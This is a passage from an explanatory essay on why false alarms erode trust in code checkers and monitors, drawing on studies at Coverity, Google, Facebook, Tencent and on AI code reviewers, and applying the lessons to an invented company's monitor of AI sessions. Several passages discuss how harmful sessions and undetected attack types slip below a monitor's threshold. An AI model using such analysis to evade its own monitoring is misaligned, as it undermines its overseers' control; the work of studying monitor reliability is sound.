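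Monitoring teams can also sample unflagged cases more heavily where harm is more likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that estimates how often users of an online platform see content that breaks its rules. The system draws a sample weighted towards risky and widely seen items, then corrects for the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. It has run daily for over a year, but it avoids the limit on human readers by using a language model to label the samples.

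The invented company could do the same with its monitor's scores. Of the 4 harmful sessions that the strict threshold misses, 3 are among the 833 that the looser threshold would have flagged. Ten random reviews a day in that band would find a harmful session about once a month, soon enough to show that the strict threshold is missing some. The fourth is among the remaining 98,991 sessions, where ten reviews a day would find one every 27 years. A kind of attack that the monitor doesn't detect at all would get a low score and fall into that larger group.

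## Why developers stopped using code checkers with many false alarms

The calculations so far assume that reviewers give each alarm the same attention, no matter how many earlier alarms were false. Axelsson doubted that people behave this way but had no evidence from computer security. There is some evidence from the software industry, where programmers have long used code checkers that are often wrong.

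### What a code checker does

Many code checks look for broken programming rules. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) gives the example that a program must release every lock it takes. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. A checker for this rule finds each place where the code takes a lock, follows the possible paths from there, and reports any path that never releases it.

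Some of these paths can't occur when the program runs, perhaps because two conditions along the way contradict each other. A report about such a path is a false alarm. To avoid all false alarms without missing any faults, the checker would have to work out exactly what the program can do. No algorithm can do that for every program, a limit that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Designers therefore have to choose between reporting doubtful paths, which raises false alarms, and ignoring them, which misses real faults.

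Bessey and colleagues, who built Coverity's checker, mostly chose to risk missing bugs rather than raise many false alarms. Their tool skipped kinds of code that caused many false alarms, and in extreme cases it skipped whole files. The Chinese technology company Tencent instead designed its own checker to miss as little as possible. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, found that at least 76% of that checker's alarms were false.

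### Coverity's thresholds

Coverity began selling its code checker in 2002, and about 700 customers had licensed it by the end of 2009. In the company's experience, when more than 30% of reports were false alarms, people could easily start to ignore the tool and miss the real bugs among the false reports. The tool ran separate checks for different kinds of fault, and the company set a 20% target for its established checks. It usually chose to raise fewer false alarms over finding more bugs. Developers seem to want a similar limit. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) cites a survey in which they expected a share below 20%.

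The first few reports mattered far more than later ones. If roughly the first three were false, people tended to dismiss the whole tool. Sales trials increased this risk, because a Coverity engineer ran the checker on millions of lines of unfamiliar code and presented the results almost immediately, with no time to remove bad reports.

If errors are independent, the first three reports will all be false 0.8% of the time when 20% of reports are false, 2.7% of the time when 30% are, and 12.5% of the time when 50% are. Such a start is therefore too rare to explain most of the trouble at 30%. It is normal, however, for a monitor that looks for rare events. At the invented company's strict setting, where only 3.4% of alarms are correct, the first three would all be false about 90% of the time.

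Obviously silly false alarms also did more damage than others. An expensive tool needed an influential supporter inside the customer's company, and that supporter's rivals could laugh at such a report.

### How true bugs come to look false

Customers decided for themselves which reports were false, and they were sometimes badly wrong. Bessey and colleagues describe a programmer whose code wrote just past the end of an array, which can corrupt the data stored after it. The programmer insisted, wrongly, that the language standard allowed this, and after a heated argument proposed agreeing to disagree. More often, people who didn't understand a report marked it false and moved on.

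Distrust of a code checker could reinforce itself. People who trusted the tool less were quicker to mark complicated bugs as false, and each such label made the tool look less reliable, which lowered trust further. Coverity saw this happen even when the original reports were correct. Bessey and colleagues had at first expected better technology to eliminate false alarms, but this cycle changed their minds, because some users would misread reports even from a tool that was always right.

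Coverity responded by dropping some of its analyses, including ones that worked. For many years it didn't report concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. Although the company could find these errors fairly easily, it struggled to explain them to many users. It could still use more sophisticated analysis to suppress false alarms, because users never had to follow that reasoning. AI monitors may face a similar limit. An alarm about a password theft that takes place over 68 messages is of little use if the reviewer can't see how the messages are connected.

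All of this is a vendor's account of its own customers, and Bessey and colleagues acknowledge the problem of drawing lessons from a single data point. The 30% figure comes from their general experience. They did not run an experiment that gave some customers a tool with more false alarms, so other differences between customers, such as how much they cared about bugs, could explain part of what they saw.

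### What Linux developers did with the reports

Records of what people did with alarms are better evidence. *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* (Guo and Engler, 2009) studied 2,125 Coverity reports from 77 scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in 2006 and 2007. (Engler also co-wrote the Coverity article.) No policy required developers to examine the reports, but they examined 61% of them and marked each one as a true bug, a false alarm or unsure.

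Developers examined a smaller share of the reports from checks that were often wrong. Across the twelve checks, the rank correlation between false alarms and this share was −0.49. The three checks with the most false alarms had the lowest shares. The table shows how responses changed after the first scan. It omits checks with few reports or few false alarms.

| Kind of fault | Rank by false alarms (12 = most) | Examined, first scan | Examined, later scans |
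|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe use of an empty (null) return value | 12 | 72% | 37% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 11 | 72% | 41% |
| Unsafe use of a negative return value | 10 | 36% | 43% |
| Writing past the end of a fixed array | 8 | 74% | 82% |
| Following an empty (null) pointer | 7 | 54% | 46% |
| Code that can never run | 6 | 71% | 88% |
| All twelve checks | | 63% | 59% |

The drop for the two noisiest checks is the study's most persuasive evidence. Each one checked for the same kind of fault throughout, so its reports probably didn't become much harder to judge, but developers now knew how often it was wrong. The third-noisiest check doesn't fit the pattern, though it produced only 42 reports. Developers lost interest in two checks but kept using the tool, and overall they examined almost as large a share of reports in later scans as in the first.

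The correlation across checks is weaker evidence, because the checks with many false alarms also differed in other ways. To judge a report about an empty return value, a developer often has to read several functions, and one developer told Guo and Engler about skipping reports that looked too hard as well as those that looked false. Developers examined 79% of the reports about fixed arrays despite a fairly high rate of false alarms, perhaps because such bugs can create security holes. The false alarm rates also come from the developers' own labels, so if Coverity's cycle was at work, distrust caused by false alarms would in turn have led developers to label more reports as false.

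Guo and Engler also compared how developers treated the same file in successive scans. Developers examined 67% of a file's reports in the next scan if they had marked an earlier one as a true bug, 56% if they had marked one as a false alarm, and 50% if they had examined none. Even marking a false alarm showed that somebody cared about the file. The file's age mattered more than whether the earlier report was a true bug or a false alarm. Developers examined 71% of reports in files less than two years old and 54% in older ones, and one developer suggested that the people who wrote the newer files were more likely to still be around.

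Delay mattered too. Of the reports that developers took more than a year to reach, they marked 54% as unsure and 11% as true bugs, compared with 17% and 33% of those they reached sooner. Part of the difference is because people deal with easy reports first. Another developer said many maintainers use their inbox as a to-do list, so they forget reports they don't act on quickly.

*How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* (Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams, 2019) studied five open-source projects, including Linux and Firefox, that had used the code checker Coverity for at least five years. Developers fixed 27% to 50% of the alerts, depending on the project. Fixes took a median of 96 days, but the median fix changed only four lines of code, so the effort of writing it can't explain much of the wait.

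At least half the alerts in each project led to no fix, but the projects kept using the tool for years. An unfixed alert may be correct, so this doesn't directly contradict Coverity's 30% limit. Imtiaz and colleagues also chose projects that were actively using the tool, so their sample excludes any that had stopped.

### Three attempts at Google

Google tried three times to make FindBugs part of its engineers' work, and *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) explains why each attempt failed. FindBugs is a free tool from the University of Maryland that searches compiled Java programs for patterns that often cause bugs. According to its makers, less than 50% of its warnings are false alarms.

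From 2006, Google ran FindBugs every night on all its code and listed the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard because it wasn't part of their usual work. Those who did had trouble telling new problems from old ones. False alarms can't explain much of this failure, since engineers who never opened the dashboard never saw them.

In the second attempt, a small team checked each night's new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. Google also held a "Fixit" week in May 2009, in which hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings (42%). They filed bug reports for 1,746 of the reviewed warnings (44%) and fixed 640 (16%). Sadowski and colleagues concluded that sorting warnings and filing reports by hand was unsustainable at a large scale.

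The third attempt put the warnings in code review, where engineers were already looking. At Google, a colleague reviews every code change before it enters the codebase. FindBugs ran on each proposed change and posted its warnings as review comments. Engineers could hide false alarms and filter out warnings that FindBugs rated as low-confidence. Google dropped the system in 2011, when it replaced its review software.

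Sadowski and colleagues give two reasons for the decision. Engineers had lost confidence in FindBugs because of effective false positives, Google's term for reports that lead to no positive action. Engineers also had personal settings that showed them different warnings about the same code, so a team couldn't be sure everyone had seen a particular problem. This attempt is the best evidence of the three that unhelpful alarms drive people away, because engineers saw the warnings at a convenient time and still stopped trusting them. But Google's term covers both false alarms and correct warnings that nobody acted on, so the account doesn't show how many warnings were wrong.

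### Correct warnings that nobody fixed

The Fixit shows how much the two can differ, because engineers recorded whether they thought each problem needed fixing. Pugh (2012), who led the development of FindBugs, reported in a talk that engineers had made about 8,000 reviews of some 4,000 warnings. In at least 81% of the reviews, the engineer said the problem must or should be fixed. By that measure, at most 19% of the warnings were unnecessary, which would have met Coverity's target.

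Even so, Sadowski and colleagues count only 640 fixes. That may be too low, since Pugh also said more than 1,500 issues disappeared from the code within several days. Engineers may have fixed some without filing a report. If 1,500 is right, about 60% of the warnings remained after a week devoted to removing them.

In *The Google FindBugs fixit* (2010), Ayewah and Pugh observed that few of the issues FindBugs reported seemed to be causing serious problems in production. The code had already been tested and reviewed and was often in daily use, so developers would probably have already found and fixed any bug that caused serious trouble. The bugs left for FindBugs to find were therefore mostly harmless. Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues had already called such bugs "real but trivial defects" in *Using FindBugs On Production Software* (2007).

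Pugh pointed out that engineers' time is limited, so fixing trivial bugs takes time from other work. Changing old code that works can also break it, and Bessey and colleagues describe many companies that left their existing bugs alone and fixed only new ones. At one customer, staff had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when an upgraded version of the tool reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the higher count made it look as though the team had lost ground.

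Poor timing and low importance are therefore hard to separate. In a later Google survey about a different checker, engineers considered 74% of the issues to be real problems when the warnings appeared while they were compiling new code, but only 21% when the same kind of issue was found in code already in the codebase.

A case at Microsoft comes closest to ruling out false alarms as the reason developers ignore warnings. *Understanding Why and Predicting When Developers Adhere to Code-Quality Standards* (Motwani and Brun, 2023) describes a product team that received a checker with 95% accuracy for an important coding standard. The team thought only about 45% of the correct warnings were worth fixing. If 95 of every 100 warnings were correct, the team would have wanted to fix about 43 and ignore 57, of which only 5 would have been false.

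The team had sensible reasons. Some warnings concerned test code that customers would never run, or code that wasn't part of the next release. In other cases the fix would have made the program slower, so developers added safety checks instead. This is one team's response to one checker, and other teams may be less selective, but it shows that a very accurate tool can still produce mostly unwanted alarms.

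### How much false alarms explain

Developers give many reasons for avoiding checkers. Johnson, Song and colleagues, in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), interviewed 16 professional developers at a large company and 4 graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought checkers were worth using, but 19 had trouble understanding the results, 17 complained that the tools were hard to customise, and 15 said the tools fitted poorly into their work. Fourteen complained about the output, a category that includes false alarms, the number of warnings and their layout. Some said false alarms would bother them less if the tools presented warnings better.

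One participant gave up on a checker for reasons other than false alarms. The developer installed FindBugs and felt productive with it at first. After a while, finding the warnings in its interface and understanding them became a burden, and the developer went back to inspecting code by hand, even though this was more work.

The interviews help identify reasons developers stopped using these tools, but they can't show which reasons mattered most. The sample is small and mostly from one company. The numbers show how many people raised a complaint, but that complaint may not have made anyone stop using the tools.

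In *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) asked 375 Microsoft developers about their difficulties with code checkers and whether and why they had stopped using them. False alarms ranked third among the difficulties, behind unsuitable default checks and badly written warnings. Only 9% of respondents, or about 34 people, had used a checker and then stopped. Of these, 24% said that their team no longer required it, 21% couldn't find one that suited them, often because of their programming language, and 18% had moved to a team or company that didn't use one.

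False alarms were not among the three main reasons developers gave for no longer using a checker, but the survey probably understates their effect. A team may stop requiring a checker because it is so often wrong. Developers who leave a checker running but ignore its warnings also wouldn't say that they had stopped using it. One respondent wrote that many people ignored their team's checker because it could raise a lot of false alarms.

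More recent work suggests that developers still complain about false alarms. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on checkers that look for security problems. More than two thirds mentioned false alarms, nearly twice as many as mentioned the next most common complaint, poor output. In some of the papers, developers gradually used a tool less until it no longer served its purpose. These counts show how widely researchers report false alarms, but they are weak evidence of how many developers stopped using checkers because of them.

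Two papers suggest that other factors also affect whether developers respond to warnings. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) cites earlier findings that developers often ignore warnings that are hard to understand, arrive outside their normal work or give them nothing to act on. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes interviews and code records showing that developers responded to warnings much more often in projects where someone was responsible for security.

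False alarms best explain cases in which developers tried to use the warnings and then stopped, as with the two noisy checks on Linux and perhaps the comments in Google's code reviews. They explain little about the unread dashboard or the bugs left over from the Fixit. If a company removed every false alarm but kept sending late or trivial warnings, many developers would probably still ignore them.

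Most of these developers could ignore a warning without consequences, whereas AI companies can assign staff to read alarms. Tencent's experience may be closer to that of AI companies. Its checker scans every code change as a compulsory step in review, and developers have to examine every alarm. Du and colleagues collected 433 of these alarms and found that 328 were false. They estimated that the actual share of false alarms was above 90%, because they had discarded many false alarms with incomplete records.

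A developer at Tencent spends about 10 minutes on an alarm. If the developer judges it false, a second reviewer spends another 10 minutes checking that decision, which offers some protection against the labelling mistakes that Coverity saw. For each real bug it finds, the company spends about an hour on false alarms when 76% of alarms are false, and three hours when 90% are.

People can evidently keep reviewing alarms when the share of false ones is three times what Coverity thought would cause trouble, if their employer requires it and pays for the time. It is less clear how well they review them. Du and colleagues interviewed only five people. They found no mistakes when they double-checked the review records, but they didn't plant known bugs among the alarms to measure how many the reviewers would miss.

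## How code checkers regained developers' trust

Tencent makes its developers examine every alarm, but Google's managers generally don't require engineers to use code checkers. After the failures with FindBugs, Google's tool builders therefore needed warnings that engineers would choose to act on. They settled on two places to show warnings and set a different limit on false alarms for each.

### Errors that stop the build

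The stricter limit applies in the compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run. Compilers can print warnings, but Google's engineers ignored them. An error stops the build, so the engineer has to deal with it before going on. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the C++ compiler team was the first to turn checks into errors, and another team then built Error Prone, a similar tool for Java.

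The first Error Prone check looked for swapped arguments. A programmer can write `checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null")` to stop a program with that message if the value `uid` is missing. If the two arguments are swapped, the program tests whether the message is missing, which it never is, so the safeguard does nothing. A report of this mistake is very unlikely to be wrong, and the fix is obvious.

Google requires checks that raise compiler errors to produce no effective false positives, because these errors interrupt people's work. The checks must also be easy to understand and concern correctness rather than style. Where possible, they should suggest a fix that a tool can apply automatically.

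Most of the work comes before a new check is launched. Google has about two billion lines of code, and switching on a new error would break every project that already contained the mistake. The Error Prone team first runs the check on the whole codebase, generates fixes, and sends each project's fixes to its owners for approval. It turns on the error only when the old mistakes are gone. One check, which finds calculations that ignore their own input, required 31 fixes. When Google surveyed engineers who had received such fixes, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% were negative. During the FindBugs Fixit, by contrast, engineers had to fix old bugs themselves, and they left many unfixed.

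### Review comments with a 10% limit

Checks for many serious faults can't meet the compiler standard, because the checker can't always be certain or because the fix would mean restructuring a lot of code. Google shows these warnings as comments in code review, through a platform called Tricorder. Google allows up to 10% of them to be effective false positives, since developers already expect some review comments to be wrong. The article's first author picked the 10% figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seems to have satisfied developers.

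*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes how a new check qualifies for the system of the same name. The check's developers run it on existing code and examine a sample of the results by hand. The warnings have to be clear and important enough for people to take seriously. They should also be fairly rare, because a pattern that turns up everywhere probably isn't causing real problems. For most checks, the system then shows only the warnings on lines that the programmer has changed.

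Google's limit is hard to compare with Coverity's target of 20% false alarms. It is stricter in one way, because a correct warning that nobody acts on counts against the check. But a mistaken warning doesn't count against the check if the developer makes the suggested change anyway, perhaps because it makes the code easier to read.

### How Tricorder uses complaints

When an engineer sends a change for review, Tricorder runs its checks and posts any warnings next to the relevant lines within a few minutes. The reviewer sees the same warnings as the author and can click "Please fix" to ask for a correction. Some warnings come with a fix that the author can apply from the review page. Reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has dealt with all the comments, so warnings are harder to ignore there than on a dashboard.

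Either of them can also click "Not useful", which leads to a bug report for the team that owns the analyzer, a program that runs one or more checks. For each analyzer, Tricorder calculates

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / (all "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix" clicks).

An analyzer that reaches 10% goes on probation, and its developers have to show progress. If it exceeds 25%, the Tricorder team may switch it off immediately, but the team usually works with the developers first. It has rarely had to remove an analyzer for good, but several times it has disabled one while the developers removed or revised noisy checks.

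One analyzer, DocComments, looks for errors in the documentation inside Java code. It started on probation, and its developer brought the rate of "Not useful" clicks below 10%. In week 24 of 2014, a new bug caused a sharp rise in these clicks. The developer used the click logs and bug reports to find the cause, and released a fix in week 33.

Developers sometimes complain about correct warnings too. One Error Prone check flagged calls that passed too many values to a function for filling in text messages. The function recognised only one placeholder, %s, but programmers kept using others. About once a week, somebody complained that the check had miscounted, though it was right every time. The team rewrote the warning to say that the function accepts only %s, and the complaints stopped. For another analyzer, Sadowski and colleagues traced 75% of bug reports to misread wording. In these cases,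 clearer text or a link to more documentation was enough, whereas Coverity had dropped some working checks because customers couldn't understand them.

Google also removed the personal settings that let engineers hide warnings in code review. According to a later book chapter by Google, complaints began at once and exposed problems with checkers whose warnings engineers had been hiding instead of reporting. A style checker for C++ had been running on files in another language, Objective-C, where its results were useless. The checker for HTML, the language of web pages, was so rarely helpful that Google switched it off.

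By January 2018 Tricorder was analyzing about 50,000 code changes a day. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, authors applied about 3,000 automatic fixes, and "Not useful" received 250 clicks. Those numbers give a not-useful rate of about 3%. Google's book chapter puts the overall rate of effective false positives at just below 5%.

The click rate is a weak measure of how many warnings engineers found unhelpful, because it leaves out every warning that nobody clicked on. In 2014, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings on an average day, which drew 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks, less than one for every 100 findings. Most findings were on unchanged lines and never appeared in the review, but Google couldn't measure how many of the others developers saw and ignored. Under Google's own definition, each ignored warning is an effective false positive.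 The clicks also miss some useful warnings, since many developers fix a problem before the reviewer has a chance to click. Sadowski and colleagues treat the clicks as a sign of annoyance, and the DocComments case shows that they are useful for that. But the clicks can't establish that developers ignore fewer than 10% of warnings.

### Infer's move into code review

Google changed its checks and how it delivered them at the same time, while Facebook came closer to changing only the delivery. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes the company's experience with Infer, a code checker that looks for faults such as crashes and memory errors.

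At first, Infer ran every night on all the code for Facebook's Android app and produced a list of issues. The Infer team reviewed the list and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Developers fixed almost none of the assigned issues, even though the team thought that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms, a rate that would have met Coverity's target.

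The team then ran Infer on each proposed code change and posted the results as code review comments, after about 15 minutes on average. The fix rate rose to over 70%, though the analysis and the share of false alarms had not changed.

Facebook's developers gave two reasons. The first was the effort of switching context. A developer who gets a report about unrelated code has to stop working on one problem, remember how the other code works, and later return to the original problem. During code review, they are already thinking about the code in question. The second was relevance. The person who wrote an old bug may have left the company, and the report may go to a developer who has never worked on that part of the app. A comment on a new change reaches the person who has just written the code.

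More than the timing changed in this before-and-after comparison. The nightly list contained old bugs, many of which may have been as unimportant as those left over for FindBugs. The review comments covered only issues that the new code change introduced, and they appeared where a colleague could see them. The difference in fix rates is too large to be chance, even with only 20 to 30 issues in the first group, but Facebook's figures can't separate the effect of each factor. They do show that a false alarm share below 20% isn't enough to make people act.

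A high fix rate isn't always necessary for developers to value a checker. Developers fixed only about half of the concurrency errors that Infer reported, but they told the Infer team they appreciated the reports because such errors are hard to track down.

### When more false alarms are worth accepting

How many false alarms a team should accept depends on what a missed bug would cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write this as a formula for OpenAI's automated code reviewer. If P is the chance that a finding is correct, the value of showing it is

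P × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − P) × damage from a false alarm.

Suppose checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does further harm equal to 5 lost minutes, for example by making people trust the tool less. If a real bug would take an hour to deal with later, findings are worth showing when at least 23% of them are correct. If it would take only 20 minutes, the threshold is 60%. For a security hole that would take 100 hours, one correct finding in 400 is enough.

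Facebook made a similar judgment with Zoncolan, a code checker for security and privacy faults. It looks for ways an outsider's input could reach sensitive parts of the company's website code. In one example, an attacker could redirect a harmless form so that submitting it deleted a user's account. When the code doesn't make clear which function a call will run, Zoncolan checks every function it could run. This makes it less likely to miss an attack but causes more false alarms, which Facebook tolerates because a missed vulnerability could harm its users.

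Facebook keeps most doubtful alarms away from ordinary developers. Zoncolan comments directly on a code change only for the most reliable kinds of alarm. Less certain ones go to the security engineer on call, who can confirm the problem and block the change. The rest go onto a list covering the whole codebase, which security engineers search when they review a project. Engineers report false alarms to Zoncolan's developers so they can improve the analysis. About a third of the kinds of alarm are reliable enough to use on new code changes.

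Over six months, Zoncolan prevented 211 severe security problems in new changes and found another 122 in existing code. Infer's list of old bugs had been almost useless, but Zoncolan's list went to specialists whose job was to look for such problems. Engineers acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's reports. That figure isn't comparable with Infer's 70% fix rate, because an alarm on Zoncolan's list counts as acted on if a security engineer opens a task for the product team.

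### What the quieter tools miss

Google's code checkers raise few false alarms partly because they are simple. Almost all of them examine one function at a time, so they can't find bugs that depend on how several functions interact. Google chose this approach because deeper analysis would have required a large investment in infrastructure and a lot of work to reduce false alarms, and there were still plenty of useful simple checks to write.

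Facebook's experience suggests that a tool that examines one function at a time can miss many important bugs. In 2017 the company looked at bugs that developers had fixed after reports from Infer. For several important types, including data races and security faults, more than half of the fixes were for bugs that involved more than one function. One bug that Infer found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, took 61 steps to trace. A single-function tool would have missed all of these. Google's code and other safeguards are different, so the share it misses may be higher or lower.

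Nobody knows how many bugs either company's tools miss. Facebook counts a miss when someone, such as an outside researcher who reports bugs for a reward, finds a vulnerability that Zoncolan should have detected. Facebook had counted about 11 misses in more than two years. Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook found by any method, but neither figure includes bugs that nobody has found.

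Tricorder's feedback therefore favors fewer warnings, since engineers can complain about a warning they didn't want but not about one they never saw. A team that narrows a check in response to complaints sees the complaints fall and may never learn which real bugs the check has stopped reporting. Facebook partly addressed this problem with Zoncolan, whose developers started from a list of past severe security bugs and asked how a code checker could have caught each one.

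### Filtering warnings with a language model

Language models offer a way to keep using a deep but noisy checker by discarding its false alarms before anyone reads them. Du and colleagues tested this on their collection of Tencent alarms, 105 of which were real bugs. They ran each method with four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.

| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs lost |
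|---|---|---|
| Model with a basic prompt | 26–52% | 16–38% |
| Model given the warning and a large amount of surrounding code (LLM4SA) | 84–96% | 14–35% |
| Model that checks whether the reported path through the code is possible (LLM4PFA) | 94–98% | 12–25% |

With Claude Opus 4, the best method would have left reviewers with about 92 real bugs and 19 false alarms. At Tencent's usual review times, checking them would take about 22 hours instead of 127. The model would cost 12 cents per alarm, but the method would also filter out 13 real bugs.

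Du and colleagues suggest that one version of this filter, which lost 14% of real bugs, could replace at least one round of manual review without making the process less reliable. That is plausible if the model replaces only the second reviewer, but much less so if nobody reads the alarms the model discards. The study used stored alarms, so it doesn't show how reviewers would behave with the filter in place.

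More recent models also discard real bugs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, tested filters on 200 warnings about Android drivers, the code that connects the operating system to a phone's hardware. Forty of the warnings were confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it discarded 11 to 18 of those 40, depending on the method.

Dismissing a warning is harder than confirming one, because the model has to rule out every way to trigger the bug instead of finding just one. One driver rejected any value above 16 before writing to a list with 16 places. An attacker could still pass this check with a huge negative number, which became 17 when the program converted it to a smaller number format. A human reviewer and an earlier filter based on a language model had both dismissed the warning about this bug.

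In Li and colleagues' own system, EVIDENT, the model writes a small program that recreates the relevant part of the driver, and a very precise code checker determines whether the error can occur there. The system discards the warning only if the checker rules the error out. The checker could still miss a bug if the model built a false assumption into the program, such as that an attacker's input always lies between 0 and 16. EVIDENT therefore rejects programs that restrict the attacker's input in this way.

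Across four models, EVIDENT removed 49% to 64% of the 160 false alarms and lost none of the 40 bugs. With so few bugs, the true loss rate could be as high as 7%. EVIDENT would also leave reviewers more to read than the other filters. With GPT-5.5, it kept 98 of the 200 warnings, and 41% of those were real. The filters that let GPT-5.5 decide lost more than a quarter of the bugs, but their overall accuracy was 2 to 5.5 percentage points higher than EVIDENT's because false alarms outnumbered bugs four to one.

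Some tests of these filters can't show whether they discard real bugs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes an evaluation on eight open-source projects in which experts examined 50 warnings, judged 43 to be false, and couldn't decide about the other 7. The filter had correctly discarded 37 of the 43. Since the sample contained no confirmed bugs, a filter that discarded every warning would have scored better.

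### Comments written by AI reviewers

Companies also have language models review code and write their own comments. OpenAI runs such a reviewer on every internal code change. Trębacz and colleagues chose to reduce its false alarms even though it would then find somewhat fewer bugs, because they expected engineers to bypass a noisy tool.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, built an AI code reviewer that more than 12,000 people used each week. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how one model looks for violations of 219 rules and a second discards comments that seem wrong. The first model once told a programmer to remove an underscore from a name that didn't contain one. In a test on stored code, the second model raised precision from 57% to 66%, but the share of problems found fell from 46% to 40%. Over 18 weeks of use, precision rose from about 25% to a peak of 75%.

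Developers did not immediately act on the better comments. Sun and colleagues measured how often someone later changed a line that the reviewer had flagged. For Go code, the rate stayed around 15% for the first ten weeks, even though precision was improving. It rose to about 20% after ByteDance added more rules, and reached 26.7% after the company started removing rules that performed poorly. Some of the comments that developers disliked were correct. One followed the usual Go guidelines in objecting to an unexplained number 100, but the developer didn't find it helpful. ByteDance now considers dropping a rule if its comments are accurate but developers rarely act on them, much as Google does with effective false positives.

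The software company Atlassian filters automated code review comments for usefulness before developers see them. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, in which one model writes comments, another checks them against the code, and a third predicts whether developers will act on them. The third model learned from more than 50,000 earlier comments and what developers did about them. In a year-long evaluation, the system wrote over 54,000 comments across more than 1,900 code repositories.

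*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined 22,326 comments that publicly available AI tools made in 178 projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code.

| Setting | What counts as uptake | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (Go code) | Someone later changes a flagged line | 26.7% | 35–46% |
| Atlassian | A later version changes the code | 38.7% | 44.5% |
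| OpenAI | The author changes the code | 52.7% | not given |
| GitHub projects | The comment leads to a code change | 0.9–19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |

The companies' own AI reviewers came fairly close to human reviewers, while the public tools were far behind. One likely reason is that a company can adapt its reviewer to its own code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers blamed incorrect AI comments on the AI's lack of knowledge about the project, and 28% blamed code or documentation that the AI hadn't seen. More than half gave the AI instructions specific to their team or repository. The GitHub study is also older than two of the three company studies, so its tools may have used weaker models.

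After Atlassian introduced the AI reviewer, the typical time to complete a code change fell by 30.8%, and people wrote 35.6% fewer comments. They may have commented less because the AI had already raised their points, or because they were reading the code less carefully. Trębacz and colleagues worry about the second possibility at OpenAI, where teams might treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

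None of the uptake figures shows that developers fixed the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, points out that reformatting a line changes it without repairing anything. Alenezi used artificial histories of small programs to test a measure that counts a problem as solved once somebody changes the flagged line. The measure counted the problem as solved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still there. The histories were designed to include such cases, so the error in real projects may be much smaller, but ByteDance's measure has the same weakness.

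An AI reviewer that filters its own comments may also discard some that identify real problems. The Japanese company GA technologies uses a reviewer called Kleene, which decides for itself whether each comment is worth showing to developers. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kleene withheld 5,590 of 13,287 comments, or 42%. Kleene records the withheld comments, so the company could have people read a random sample to estimate how many real problems it discards.

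## How false alarms change people's responses

Linux developers stopped looking at many reports from two unreliable code checks, while reviewers at Tencent kept examining every alarm because their employer required it. Neither case isolates the effect of false alarms, because nobody varied how often they occurred while keeping everything else the same. Psychologists have run laboratory experiments that do this since the 1980s, and medical researchers have since filmed nurses and timed their responses to alarms on real patients.

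Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" when people respond more slowly, or not at all, because earlier alarms were false. Shlomo Breznitz, who brought the term into research, ran experiments in which volunteers expected an electric shock that didn't come. They reacted with less fear to the next warning. "Alarm fatigue" is a broader term, used mostly in hospitals, that also covers the effect of the number of alarms. A nurse may tire of 200 alarms a day even if most of them are correct.

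### Responding to some alarms and ignoring others

Fear of a shock is very different from a decision at work, so later researchers gave people a task. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 students perform a demanding task while aircraft cockpit alarms sounded. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all alarms or to none.

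Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, responding to all of them is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 for true alarms answered, plus 0.25 × 0.25 for false ones ignored). When true alarms are rare, matching means ignoring nearly every alarm. At the invented company's strict setting, 3.4% of the 176 daily alarms are correct. Reviewers who matched that rate would open 6 random alarms a day and see a harmful session about once every five days.

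Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested lower levels of precision. In the first of four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product for faults. The system always flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. By changing only how many containers were faulty, the researchers made 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms correct.

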